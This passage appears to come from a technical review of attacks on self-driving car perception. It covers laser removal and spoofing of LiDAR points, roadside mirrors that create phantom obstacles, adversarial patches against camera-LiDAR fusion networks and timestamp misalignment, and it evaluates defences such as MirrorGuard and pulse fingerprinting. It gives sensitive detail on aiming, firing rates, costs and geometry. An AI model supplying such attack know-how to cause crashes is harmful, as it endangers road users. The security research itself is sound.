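| VLP-16, high-frequency removal | 0/10 | 6/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 each |
| VLP-32c, high-frequency removal | 1/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 each |
| Helios, high-frequency removal | 0/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 each |
| XT32, high-frequency removal | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 each |

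Without an attack, Apollo always stopped in time. It had probably already detected the sedan when the attack began, so the attack only had to make it lose track of the sedan. In one run with the Helios, the sedan reappeared before the crash, but too briefly to make Apollo stop.

No collisions occurred in 70 attacked runs with the XT32, even though the attack sometimes fooled the detector in single frames. Sato and colleagues suggest that the attack did not remove the sedan often enough to fool the tracker.

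Random timing may protect less against removal attacks than the researchers concluded. They rated it highly effective because the attack fooled detectors 35% less often with the Helios than with the VLP-16. But random timing should make little difference to an attack that fires constantly, and it did not prevent the crashes. On the Horizon, which also randomises its timing, the attack removed 80% of the points in the affected area, about the same share as on the VLP-16. The Helios may have done better partly because the laser could not fully cover its unusually tall field of view.

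The researchers describe no camera detections or fusion step in these runs. The collision rates therefore show how often the vehicle crashes when the LiDAR loses an obstacle, but not whether a working camera would have prevented the crash.

### Keeping a laser on a moving car

At 100 m, an aiming error of 1 degree puts the attacker's laser beam 1.7 m off target, enough to miss a roof-mounted LiDAR. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system that finds the LiDAR by detecting the laser light it emits (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). An infrared camera records this light as a bright spot, a neural network locates the spot, and a motor turns the attacking laser towards the sensor. A wide beam makes up for small aiming errors.

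In a stationary test, the infrared camera located three LiDAR models at 20 m in at least 90% of attempts. The earlier method, which looks for the sensor's shape in an ordinary camera image, failed at 10 m. The new system turns only horizontally, so it needs a flat, straight road, and the attacker must know the LiDAR's height. The device cost about $2,300, and the researchers also used roughly $10,000 of laboratory equipment.

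### Adaptive removal against fingerprinting

The second study also looked for a way around fingerprinting. A real sensor has to accept small differences in the gap between its two pulses. If attack pulses arrive in quick succession, one of them may fall within that tolerance:

chance of passing the check = tolerance / time between attack pulses, up to a maximum of 1

If the tolerance is 100 nanoseconds and the attack pulses are 400 nanoseconds apart, a false echo would pass 25% of the time. Firing faster raises this chance but overheats the laser, which weakens its pulses, so they may no longer overpower the real echo.

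Adaptive high-frequency removal avoids the overheating by firing at the highest rate only while the LiDAR scans the target. If the target lies within 20 of the sensor's 360 horizontal degrees and half of its vertical range, the laser can stay idle for about 97% of each sweep. The attacker needs to know roughly where the LiDAR is scanning but doesn't have to predict every pulse.

In bench tests, the adaptive attack removed all of the Hesai AT128's points in a 20-by-16-degree window and 96% of the XT32's. Ordinary high-frequency removal had removed at most about 20%. Outdoors, with a real car 12 m from the XT32, Apollo 6.0's PointPillars model missed the car 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

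Fingerprinting still limited how much the attacker could hide. On the XT32, widening the attack to 30 degrees reduced the removal rate to 78%, and widening it to 60 degrees reduced it to 38%. A nearby car can span more than 30 degrees, so it would be harder to hide than a pedestrian. Fingerprinting gave no protection within the same window on a third LiDAR that uses it, the Livox Mid-360, because ordinary high-frequency removal was already fast enough to defeat it.

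### Sensor tests at up to 60 km/h

For the moving tests, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The attacking laser was 2 m from the lane, and a pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 m from the laser. The laser began firing when the car was about 110 m away. The researchers made four drives at each speed and recorded how often a detector missed the pedestrian.

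They attacked the Horizon with ordinary high-frequency removal and the AT128 with the adaptive version. The attack columns below give the results at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: missed under attack | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
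| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence that a laser can follow a fast car. The attack worked at least as well at high speeds as at low ones, and it hid the pedestrian for most of the distance critical to whether the car can stop. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. With a 0.3-second reaction delay and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance would be about 28 m.

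The AT128 results are less clear. Beyond 50 m, the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and never with it, but at 20 to 30 m it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The often-repeated claim of at least 96% success down to the braking distance therefore applies only to the Horizon. The researchers attribute the weaker results at close range to their attack system, which sometimes failed to register the LiDAR's light and so did not start the burst of pulses, a problem they consider fixable. The high miss rate without an attack suggests that Apollo's detector was poorly suited to this sensor or scene.

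Each percentage at 60 km/h comes from few measurements. The car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so at ten sweeps a second the four drives would give only about 24 sweeps for each distance range. These sweeps aren't independent, because the laser's aim changes little from one to the next.

The researchers also injected a phantom wall at 60 km/h, using the older VLP-32c. At 20 to 30 m from the wall, the sensor recorded an average of 1,016 fake points across about 10 degrees. A flat wall suits an attack on this LiDAR because the attacker doesn't need to control its paired beams separately. No driving software processed the data during any of the high-speed drives, so they don't show whether the attacks would cause emergency stops or collisions.

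### Whole-vehicle tests with Autoware

Sato and colleagues ran a separate closed-loop road test with PIXKIT, a small electric development vehicle controlled by Autoware.AI 1.14.1. Its VLP-32c LiDAR had neither random timing nor fingerprinting. They tested two kinds of attack while driving it at night on a private road.

| | Removal attack | Injection attack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 5 km/h | 15 km/h |
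| Obstacle | Inflatable mock car the size of an SUV | Phantom wall |
| Without attack | Stopped 7 m before the mock car | Kept driving |
| With attack | Drove into the mock car | Stopped and stayed still during the attack |
| Number of trials | Not reported | Not reported |

The researchers limited the removal runs to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the test facility. The low speed makes aiming easier, but it also requires hiding the obstacle almost until impact. A vehicle at 5 km/h can stop within 0.6 m, assuming a 0.3-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². The mock car therefore had to stay undetected for over four seconds after the vehicle passed its normal stopping point. This is plausible, because a car 2 m wide spans 53 degrees from 2 m away, and high-frequency removal had affected 76 degrees of this LiDAR's view in bench tests.

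This test shows that a laser can make a real self-driving vehicle hit an obstacle. The paper doesn't report how many runs were made or how many failed, so the test doesn't provide a collision rate. It also doesn't show what Autoware would have done at 60 km/h or with a newer LiDAR.

The experiment also did not test fusion. Autoware detected obstacles by clustering LiDAR points, and the researchers don't mention using a camera or any other sensor. An attack on a vehicle that detects obstacles with LiDAR alone gives no evidence of how well fusion would work, yet the researchers cite the attack's success on a complete stack when they argue that fusion is far from a sufficient defence. They also point out, correctly, that cameras and radars have their own weaknesses.

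### Defences and their costs

Sato and colleagues recommend random timing for all future LiDARs because they judge that it has little effect on processing time, doesn't reduce the sensor's range and poses no extra risk to people's eyes. It is a good defence against phantoms for many detectors, but their own crash results give little reason to rely on it against high-frequency removal.

Stronger fingerprinting would help more against removal, but it requires more pulses for each measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so a sensor that sends N pulses can give each only 1/N of the power. The strength of an echo falls roughly with the square of the distance, which gives:

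new range = old range / √N

Going from one pulse to four would cut a 120 m range to 60 m. A car on a fast road may need that range more than protection from a rare attack. Sato and colleagues suggest that 1,550 nm light might ease this tradeoff, because the eye tolerates more of it.

Software could also look for the attack, since high-frequency removal leaves scattered points that rarely occur in normal scenes. Sato and colleagues suggest measuring this randomness and slowing the car when it appears, but they did not test a detector in either conference study. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article, addresses detection as well as the high-speed attacks. As with the alarms proposed in 2023, detecting the attack would not restore the hidden obstacle.

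*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the attacked point cloud is too close to random noise to reveal the original scene. Its method therefore uses data from an earlier stage, the full waveform, which is the light signal the receiver records over time. A LiDAR normally keeps only selected echoes from this signal.

Other researchers are changing the sensor itself. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a LiDAR chip that uses two kinds of fingerprint and chooses random parameters for every shot. The design assumes the attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict those parameters. The paper cites adaptive removal as a reason timing fingerprints alone are not enough.

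Random timing and pulse signatures may also protect localisation, the software that works out the vehicle's position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world laser attack on the localisation of a LiDAR-equipped robot during a long drive. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends this type of attack to more environments, but states that it needs a known scan pattern and may work less well on LiDARs with random timing or pulse signatures. A camera that correctly detects every obstacle would not necessarily correct a localisation error, because the error is in the vehicle's estimate of its position on the map.

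### Which simulated assumptions hold up

The early studies underestimated how many points an attacker could inject into a VLP-16 and used shorter distances than the laser can now cover. The 2023 crash simulations assumed an attack from farther away than the 10 m the same researchers had tested outdoors, which seemed generous to the attacker at the time. After the 110 m road test, distance alone is no longer a good reason to dismiss those simulations, at least on a flat, straight road.

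The same studies assumed too much control over the fake points on other LiDARs. The optimised patterns of 2019 and the copied cars of 2020 needed points at chosen positions, but the researchers added them to recordings from 64-beam sensors, where nobody had demonstrated such control. The frustum attack of 2022 needs less control because a random cloud of points can be enough. The Helios's small timing errors might leave such a cloud intact, while the Horizon's would probably scatter it. Nobody has tested the frustum attack under these conditions.

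Simulating a removal attack by deleting every point in a sector is also unrealistic for newer LiDARs, because the real attack leaves noise behind. This noise sometimes produces a brief detection, which helps the car. But it could also defeat the azimuth-based detector of 2023, which reports an attack only when it finds a gap with no points.

The nine LiDARs included no 1,550-nanometre models and none of the proprietary designs in Waymo's robotaxis. Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight driving companies, and one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate before publication. It remains untested whether a laser can make a car driving itself at ordinary road speed crash while a working camera still detects the obstacle.

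## Mirrors that create phantom obstacles, 2025-2026

A mirror redirects a LiDAR's own pulses, so random timing and pulse fingerprints don't protect against it. *Seeing is Deceiving* showed that mirror tiles costing about $60 can make a self-driving car stop for an obstacle that isn't there. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reproduced the attack in closed-loop runs of Autoware and tested a defence.

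### How a mirror moves or hides an object

A LiDAR's distance calculation assumes that each pulse travels straight to a surface and back. A pulse that hits a mirror instead bounces to another object, returns to the mirror, and travels from there to the sensor. Half of this longer path becomes the measured distance:

measured distance = LiDAR to mirror + mirror to object

The LiDAR places the point in the direction in which it fired the pulse. If the mirror is 5 m away and the object is 3 m from the mirror, the point appears 8 m away, behind the mirror. Many such points together form a copy of the object at its mirror image. For an object at q, a flat mirror through a point m, and a vector n of length 1 perpendicular to the mirror, the copy appears at:

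q′ = q − 2 × ((q − m) · n) × n

The term (q − m) · n is the object's distance from the mirror's plane, so the formula moves the object straight through the mirror to the same distance on the other side.

The mirror can reflect the victim's own car. In the main scenario, a mirror at the corner of an intersection reflects LiDAR pulses onto the side of the turning car, and the LiDAR records a copy of the car on the path ahead.

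A mirror also hides whatever stands behind it. An opaque board would too, but the LiDAR would normally detect the board as an obstacle, while a mirror reflects most of the light away from the sensor. An upright mirror is especially deceptive because the mirror image of a flat road is also a flat road. Suppose the LiDAR is 2.2 m above the road and a pulse hits an upright mirror 3 m ahead, 0.3 m above the road. The reflected pulse reaches the road about 0.5 m in front of the mirror, but the LiDAR places the point about 0.5 m behind the mirror at road level, where it would detect the road if nothing were there.

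The researchers tested this with a stationary car and a 50 cm traffic cone 4 m ahead. A 60 by 40 cm mirror removed all of the cone's points at all four angles tested, and Autoware's map marked the cone's position as free space. They did not test how the car would drive in this case, and it would reach the mirror before the cone. *Invisible but Detected* describes a related attack in which mirror sheets remove nearly all LiDAR points at 1 to 14 m and leave false shadows that fool detectors.

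### Measurements by mirror size and angle

To measure phantom obstacles, the researchers drove a car with a 128-beam Ouster LiDAR towards a mirror at 8 km/h, starting about 20 m away. They used three mirror sizes and three angles. Bouferroum and colleagues later labelled the phantom's points by hand in 224 sweeps from these nine recordings. Dividing the number of points by the number of sweeps gives these averages:

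| Mirror area | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 m² | 105 | 28 | 8 |
| 0.36 m² | 216 | 77 | 31 |
| 0.60 m² | 250 | 104 | 37 |

A larger mirror adds points to the phantom without moving it. The mirror's angle changes both the number of points and the phantom's position. At 30°, the phantom appeared suddenly when the car was close to the mirror. At 60°, it appeared earlier, farther away and for longer, but with fewer points. At 45°, it flickered from one sweep to the next.

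In these tests, Autoware used the LiDAR detector CenterPoint. In the examples the researchers show, CenterPoint classified the phantom from the smallest mirror as an unknown object and the phantoms from the two larger mirrors as cars, with 65% and 74% confidence. But when Bouferroum and colleagues ran CenterPoint on all 216 recorded sweeps that contained a phantom, with a confidence threshold of 0.35, it reported a car in only 13.

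Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the car's path, so a phantom doesn't need to look like a car. Bouferroum and colleagues also tried a simpler method that groups nearby points without identifying the object. With the largest mirror, this method and Autoware's tracker put a phantom in the car's path in 41 of 85 sweeps.

### Vehicle tests at 8 km/h

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, the researchers also let Autoware drive a Kia Soul towards the largest mirror at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. At 30°, the phantom appeared less than 3 m away, near the end of the turn, and the car braked hard. At 45°, the car stopped partway through the turn, and at 60°, it stopped before the turn began.

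The researchers report that the vehicle stopped in every successful attack, but they don't report how many attacks they tried, so a stop rate can't be calculated. The project's website, *Research Summary*, gives a 100% success rate, but this refers to mirror configurations that caused a perception failure, not to driving runs.

At 8 km/h, the stop itself poses little danger to the people in the car. With a 0.3-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop in about 1.1 m. The greater risk, which the researchers studied in simulation, is that a vehicle behind fails to stop.

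### The first simulated rear-end collision

In the CARLA simulator, two cars approached a T-intersection. BehaviorAgent, a scripted driver included with it, drove the lead car. The test code calculated where a mirror would create a phantom obstacle and added a cluster of points there to the car's LiDAR data.

According to the timeline in *Research Summary*, the phantom appeared at 11.0 seconds, the lead car started emergency braking at 11.2 seconds, and the second car hit it at 12.0 seconds. All three mirror configurations the researchers list ended in a collision.

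They write that the lead car's perception stack identified the points as a hazard, but they name no detector that could have passed this information to BehaviorAgent. Scripted drivers of this kind usually get the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, without processing LiDAR data, so it is unclear whether BehaviorAgent acted on a real LiDAR detection or the test code gave it the phantom. If the test code supplied the phantom, the simulation shows what can happen after a sudden stop but provides no evidence that mirrored points would cause one.

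The point counts are another reason for doubt. The three phantoms had about 200, 55 and 25 points, yet all three triggered an emergency stop. The 200-point phantom came from a 0.18 m² mirror at 30°, which averaged only 105 points in the real recordings.

The published formula for the phantom's sideways position doesn't fully describe the simulation either:

sideways offset = 0.98 × distance to mirror × tan(2 × mirror angle) − 0.05 m

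One of the three configurations used an angle of 45°, but the formula is undefined at that angle because it requires the tangent of 90°. So the code must have used a different formula or measured the angle differently.

The collision also seems to have required the second car to follow very closely. If both cars were travelling at 25 km/h, the second car would have covered 6.9 m in the one second between the phantom's appearance and the crash. The lead car would have covered about 4 m if it braked steadily to a stop during the last 0.8 seconds, so the gap between them would have been less than 3 m when the phantom appeared. A driver following that closely might hit a car that stopped suddenly for any reason.

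### Autoware in a closed-loop test

Bouferroum and colleagues replaced the scripted driver with a full driving stack. Autoware drove a virtual car through a right turn in CARLA, using CenterPoint and Autoware's standard tracker and planner. The car would stop only if the mirrored points passed through all three.

They also simulated the mirror more accurately. CARLA's LiDAR does not simulate mirror reflections, so they placed a second virtual LiDAR at the mirror image of the first. The software kept only the second LiDAR's pulses that passed through the mirror's outline, and removed the points of real objects that the mirror would block. In an indoor test with a real mirror, the measured points around the phantom were a median of 6 cm from the nearest simulated point.

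The researchers tested mirror angles of 45° and 60°. They also ran a control with the board in place but its reflection switched off, to check whether the planner would stop for the board itself. In separate runs at 45°, a second car followed the first.

| | Stops at 45° | Stops at 60° | Rear-end collisions at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/5 |
| Board with reflection off | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/4 |
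| No attack, with MirrorGuard | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/5 |
| Attack, with MirrorGuard | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/5 |

The control is good evidence that the reflection caused the stops. At 45°, all 88 of the planner's stop messages also listed the phantom's track as the reason.

The ten runs in each group differed only in Autoware's start-up timing, so they show that the result is repeatable at this junction, but not how often a mirror would work at others. The researchers also chose angles that let them keep the board out of the car's path and the phantom in view for long enough.

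The following car took 1.75 seconds to react to the lead car's braking, within the range measured for drivers facing an unexpected event. A car at 8 km/h covers 3.9 m in that time. The researchers do not report the impact speed, but it was probably low, because the lead car slowed to about 7 km/h in the turn even without an attack.

### Why the phantom disappeared as the car approached

At 45°, the car stopped for a median of 0.88 seconds before driving on. No stop at either angle lasted two seconds.

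The LiDAR records only the part of the reflected car that is visible in the mirror. As the car approached, this part became smaller, and CenterPoint's confidence score for the phantom car fell below 0.35. The tracker then deleted the phantom car, although every sweep still contained 104 to 278 mirrored points.

A single-frame test would count a frame from early in the approach as a successful attack and one from slightly later as a failure, and would miss the car's brief stop in between. The prepared point clouds behind the 2019 Apollo emergency stop could not have shown this sequence either. Here the car's approach ended the attack, but the car was still stopped long enough for the following car to hit it.

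The tracker can also react too late to make the car stop. On a straight road at 30 km/h, it reported a phantom car in six of ten drives, but in four of these it did so only after the last mirrored points had disappeared. All phantoms reported on this road, at any speed tested, were at least 5.9 m to the side of the car's path. The stops in Autoware therefore happened during slow turns, and nobody has shown that a roadside mirror can stop a car on a fast, straight road.

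### How MirrorGuard finds mirrored points

CARLO, the 2020 defence that checks whether laser beams pass through a supposed car, caught none of the 191 phantoms that Bouferroum and colleagues tested. This is probably because a mirror leaves no points behind the phantom along the same beams.

MirrorGuard instead looks for the mirror. It searches each sweep for large, flat, upright surfaces and then for groups of points behind them. For each point p, it calculates where the straight line from the LiDAR crosses the plane of the surface:

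λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

As before, m is a point on the surface and n is perpendicular to the surface. λ is the fraction of the distance along the line from the sensor to the point at which the crossing lies. If the mirror is 5 m straight ahead and the phantom is at 8 m, λ is 5/8, or 0.625. If λ is between 0 and 1, the surface is in front of the point. If the crossing also lies within the board's edges, the point cannot be a direct echo, because the pulse would have to pass through an opaque board.

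Small errors in locating the board make these geometric tests less reliable. In the real recordings, about 9% of the points they removed did not belong to a phantom. MirrorGuard therefore also checks brightness. The light reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so a mirror that reflects 80% of the light would leave 64%. The phantoms in these recordings had only 14% to 17% of the brightness of other objects at the same distance, so other factors must also have weakened the signal.

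MirrorGuard's main checks require a suspicious group of points to appear in at least four sweeps. Until the checks finish, MirrorGuard withholds points from the same directions, so it can still remove the phantom from the earliest sweeps.

In the closed-loop attacks, MirrorGuard removed 98.89% of the phantom's points at 45° and 98.36% at 60°. At 45°, the 22 to 40 points left in each run formed no track. The car never stopped, and the following car never hit it. In the real recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 1.7% of the points it removed did not belong to a phantom.

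### False alarms and delays

MirrorGuard removed no LiDAR points in 27 simulated drives without an attack. In two real city drives, it removed no points from the car's path and at most 0.0134% elsewhere, all from dark real objects. The two real drives contain only 459 sweeps, about 46 seconds at ten sweeps a second, which is too little data to estimate how often MirrorGuard would delete something important.

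Shop windows and wet roads also create mirror images in ordinary traffic, but the researchers have not tested these systematically. When the researchers placed a pedestrian next to a simulated phantom, MirrorGuard removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's points.

The delay MirrorGuard adds may matter more. Points from suspicious directions reached Autoware after 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds for other points. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 m in 0.73 seconds, and points from a pedestrian who stepped in front of a suspected mirror would arrive just as late. In the real recordings, MirrorGuard held back an average of 4.9% of each sweep.

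Requiring several sweeps also limits the driving speeds at which MirrorGuard works. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in 2 of 10 drives because the phantom was visible for only three sweeps. Autoware's tracker hardly registered these brief phantoms either, so the misses would probably have had little effect.

An attacker who knows how MirrorGuard works could try to make the phantom brighter. With the brightness doubled, the car still did not stop in any of ten runs. MirrorGuard does not address mirrors that hide objects, or curved and moving mirrors.

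### Whether a camera would expose the phantom

Neither study reports camera detections in the runs where Autoware drove. The stops therefore show how Autoware reacts when it detects obstacles with LiDAR alone and do not test fusion. *Research Summary* attributes the stop at 60° to a false detection that overwhelmed sensor fusion, but the paper describes no second sensor in that test.

*Seeing is Deceiving* proposes camera fusion as a defence, on the assumption that only the LiDAR registers the phantom. I doubt that assumption holds for an ordinary mirror. A camera near the LiDAR would record the same reflected car in the same direction, and the car would look as large as a real one at the phantom's distance. Even a stereo camera would place the reflection behind the mirror. A mirror phantom could therefore be harder to expose than a frustum phantom, which a camera's own distance estimate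 can reveal.

However, the mirror would show only part of the car, so a camera detector might not recognise it. A thermal camera may be more useful, because in the researchers' thermal images, the spot where the phantom appeared in the LiDAR data was no warmer than the ground around it.

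## Attacks on learned fusion tested only on recorded data

Researchers have tested most attacks on learned fusion, in which one network combines camera and LiDAR features, on recorded scenes without a planner or a moving car. Attacking a single sensor was often enough to make a network miss an object, because corrupted data from one sensor can cancel correct data from the other. It is much less certain how many of these misses would end in a crash.

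### How a patch in the image can cancel LiDAR evidence

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six camera-LiDAR networks with coloured patches that change the camera image but not the LiDAR data. The camera seems like the wrong sensor to attack, because it adds little to LiDAR in the results they cite for BEVFusion. One version of that network has a mean average precision (detection quality averaged over object classes, where 1 is the best score) of 0.227 with cameras alone, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with both.

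The attack works because a fusion network adds up features from both sensors. In the simplest case, with one camera feature a and one LiDAR feature b, the fused feature is:

c = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

Suppose a network combines a camera feature a and a LiDAR feature b into a fused feature c = w₁a + w₂b. A patch that changes a by Δ changes c by w₁ × Δ, however good the LiDAR data is. For example, suppose w₁ is 0.4, w₂ is 0.6, both features equal 1 for a clearly visible car, and the network reports a car when c exceeds 0.5. Normally c is 1. If the camera fails and a drops to 0, c is 0.6 and the network still reports the car. If a patch drives a to −1, c falls to 0.2 and the network misses the car, even though the LiDAR data alone would have revealed it.

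Object-level fusion limits this kind of damage because an "either" rule still accepts the LiDAR detection when the camera detector misses the car. The example also shows why tests with blank or noisy images are a poor guide to the effect of an attack. Cheng and colleagues found that random noise in the images harmed fusion networks much less than random noise in the point cloud, but an optimised patch pushes the features in the most harmful direction.

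### Finding the sensitive parts of the image

The patch method has two stages. In the first, the software searches for the parts of the image where changes do the most harm. It uses a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each small block of pixels. If x is the original image and p is an arbitrary pattern of the same size, the altered image is:

x′ = x × (1 − M) + p × M

An optimiser adjusts M and p together to minimise this sum, in which λ is a weight:

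average squared detection score + λ × average squared mask value

The first term falls as the network's confidence in the objects drops, and the second falls as the mask covers less of the image. After 2,000 steps, the mask's values remain high only where changing the image lowers the first term by more than it raises the second. Cheng and colleagues call a network object-sensitive if the mask's average value on objects is more than three times its average on the background, and globally sensitive otherwise.

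Four of the six networks were object-sensitive. The other two, versions of BEVFusion from MIT and Peking University, were globally sensitive, so even a patch on empty road could affect them. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the transformer that both versions use to process images, which relates distant parts of an image better than a convolutional network does. When they retrained MIT's version with a convolutional network instead, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. They recommend that design as a defence, but compared only the masks and do not report repeating the patch attack on the retrained network.

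In the second stage, the software optimises a patch for a fixed place on the road or a vehicle. It simulates how the flat patch would look from the car's camera and varies its brightness and colour. The attack is white-box, and the attacker must first record sensor data at the chosen junction or behind the chosen vehicle.

### Patches on the road and on a car

For the road attack, Cheng and colleagues used one nuScenes clip of a car waiting at a traffic light. They optimised a 2 by 2.5 m patch, 7 m ahead of the car, on the first half of the clip and tested it on the second half. For the other attack, they used another clip and put a 1 by 1 m patch on the back of the vehicle the car was following, covering about a ninth of its rear. The table also includes BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

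| Network | Road patch: mean average precision, before → after | Patch on vehicle: average detection score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
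| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The headline drop from 0.824 to 0.353 comes from one network at one junction. The road patch had almost no effect on the four object-sensitive fusion networks.

The patch on the vehicle worked on all six fusion networks, lowering the vehicle's average score from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that the researchers required for a detection. The camera-only BEVFormer lost 90% of its score and the fusion networks lost 79% on average, so correct LiDAR data preserved only a little of the networks' confidence. The vehicle may still have scored above 0.3 in some frames, and a tracker may need only a few of those to keep tracking it.

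To test a printed road patch, Cheng and colleagues photographed three people at a real crossing and replaced the front camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs. The people stood where pedestrians had stood in the original recording, so the original LiDAR data still roughly matched. With the patch on the ground, the pedestrians' average score in Peking University's BEVFusion fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The pattern therefore still worked after being printed and photographed, although no camera and LiDAR recorded the scene together.

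### Fake LiDAR points above a car

An attacker can also change the LiDAR data without changing the images. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Yang, Ji and colleagues hid cars from the fusion network MVX-Net by adding points above their roofs. Unlike the laser removal attacks, this attack kept all of the cars' own points.

MVX-Net projects each LiDAR point onto the image and attaches the image features at that pixel. The camera therefore adds detail to LiDAR points, but the network cannot propose a car from the image alone. A fake point above a car's roof presumably gets the features of whatever is in the image there, such as a tree or the sky.

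The search begins with random points and keeps each point's direction fixed, so that no two points lie on the same laser beam. It changes only their distances. The quantity that it lowers is:

sum over candidate boxes of (overlap with the real car × logarithm of confidence)

The search concentrates on suppressing the boxes that fit the real car well, because they count most. If the system still detects the car, the search starts again from new random points.

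On 100 KITTI cars, the attack success rate was 39% with 20 points and 99% with 200, with little improvement beyond 100. Distant cars were easier to hide because they return fewer points of their own. The attack also worked better on cars directly ahead, where a missed car is most dangerous.

These are best-case figures for the attacker. Yang and colleagues used the network's parameters and could check each result before trying again. They fired no laser and, like the studies of 2019 and 2020, assumed precise control over points on a 64-beam LiDAR. Random pulse timing would disturb the distances that the search adjusts. They also assumed that a laser can cover at most about 10 degrees, but the space they used is 3.6 m wide, which spans more than 10 degrees when the car is closer than about 21 m. Some of the nearer attacks may therefore have needed wider coverage than they assumed possible.

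### Comparing fusion with a single sensor

A fusion network that fails under attack may still be safer than a single-sensor network. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that fusion was usually more robust when an attacker changed one sensor's data. They tested 2D detection, in which the network draws boxes in the image but does not have to locate objects in space. Their result is compatible with the success of Cheng and colleagues' patches, because a fusion network can lose less confidence than a camera-only model and still fail to detect the vehicle.

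They also found that training a fusion network on attacks against one sensor often made the network less robust. A developer who trains it only against camera attacks could therefore weaken the whole network.

*Unity is Strength?* (2024) examines whether fusion improves robustness and how this depends on the network's design. Its benchmark applies five types of LiDAR attack and six types of camera attack to seven fusion models and five single-sensor models. Including single-sensor models is an advantage over the study of points above a car, which has no LiDAR-only model for comparison. The benchmark reproduces the effects of physical sensor attacks in the data and measures object detection, so its scores do not reflect a planner's response.

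Ordinary faults cause similar problems. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) concludes that current fusion methods have a fundamental flaw and can fail when the LiDAR malfunctions, even if the camera still works.

### A phantom in both sensors' data

A phantom that appears in both the image and the point cloud is the hardest for fusion to reject, because even a rule that requires both sensors to detect an object accepts it. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) proposed an attacker who projects an infrared pattern for the camera and injects matching points into the LiDAR data. A network that attaches image features to LiDAR points would then give the fake points the features of the fake image.

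The researchers used software instead of building such equipment. They inserted pictures and matching point clusters into 400 KITTI scenes, 20 to 40 m ahead of the car. They counted an attack as successful if the model detected an object of the right class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

| Phantom | Detected | Average confidence when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 | 0.75 |
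| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 0.56 |
| Total | 342 of 400 (85.5%) | 0.66 |

It is unclear how much the picture contributed. The detector was PointPillars, which usually receives only LiDAR points. Khan and Hasan describe it as the last step of a fusion pipeline, but they don't report testing the fake points and the fake picture separately. In 2020, Sun and colleagues fooled PointPillars 83.6% of the time with about 60 fake points and no change to the image. The two tests differ in other ways, but the 85.5% could come almost entirely from the LiDAR data.

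Inserting the data by software also skips the hardest part of the attack. On a road, the attacker would have to keep the fake points aligned with the fake picture while the car moves, and deliver both within the same fusion cycle of roughly a tenth of a second. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide spans about 1.1 degrees at 30 m, so an aiming error of little more than a degree would separate the points from the picture. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone could create such a phantom outside software.

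### Pairing sensor data from different moments

Cameras and LiDARs record at different rates, so fusion software pairs images and point clouds by their timestamps. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) presents DejaVu, an attack that exploits this pairing by making old data look current, without changing any pixels or LiDAR points. If an old point cloud carries a new timestamp, the software pairs it with the latest image, and the network receives data from two different moments as if it were one scene.

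The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, for example through a diagnostic port, a remotely hacked component or a compromised supplier. This assumes much more access than an attack with a laser or a patch at the roadside, and is closer to the malware that Hallyburton and colleagues tested in 2023.

A delay of a single LiDAR frame reduced MVX-Net's average precision for KITTI cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100, while delaying the camera had almost no effect. For BEVFusion on nuScenes, the results for cars were:

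| Delayed by one frame | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 88.8 |
| Camera | About 82 |
| LiDAR | 30.5 |
| Both | 9.6 |

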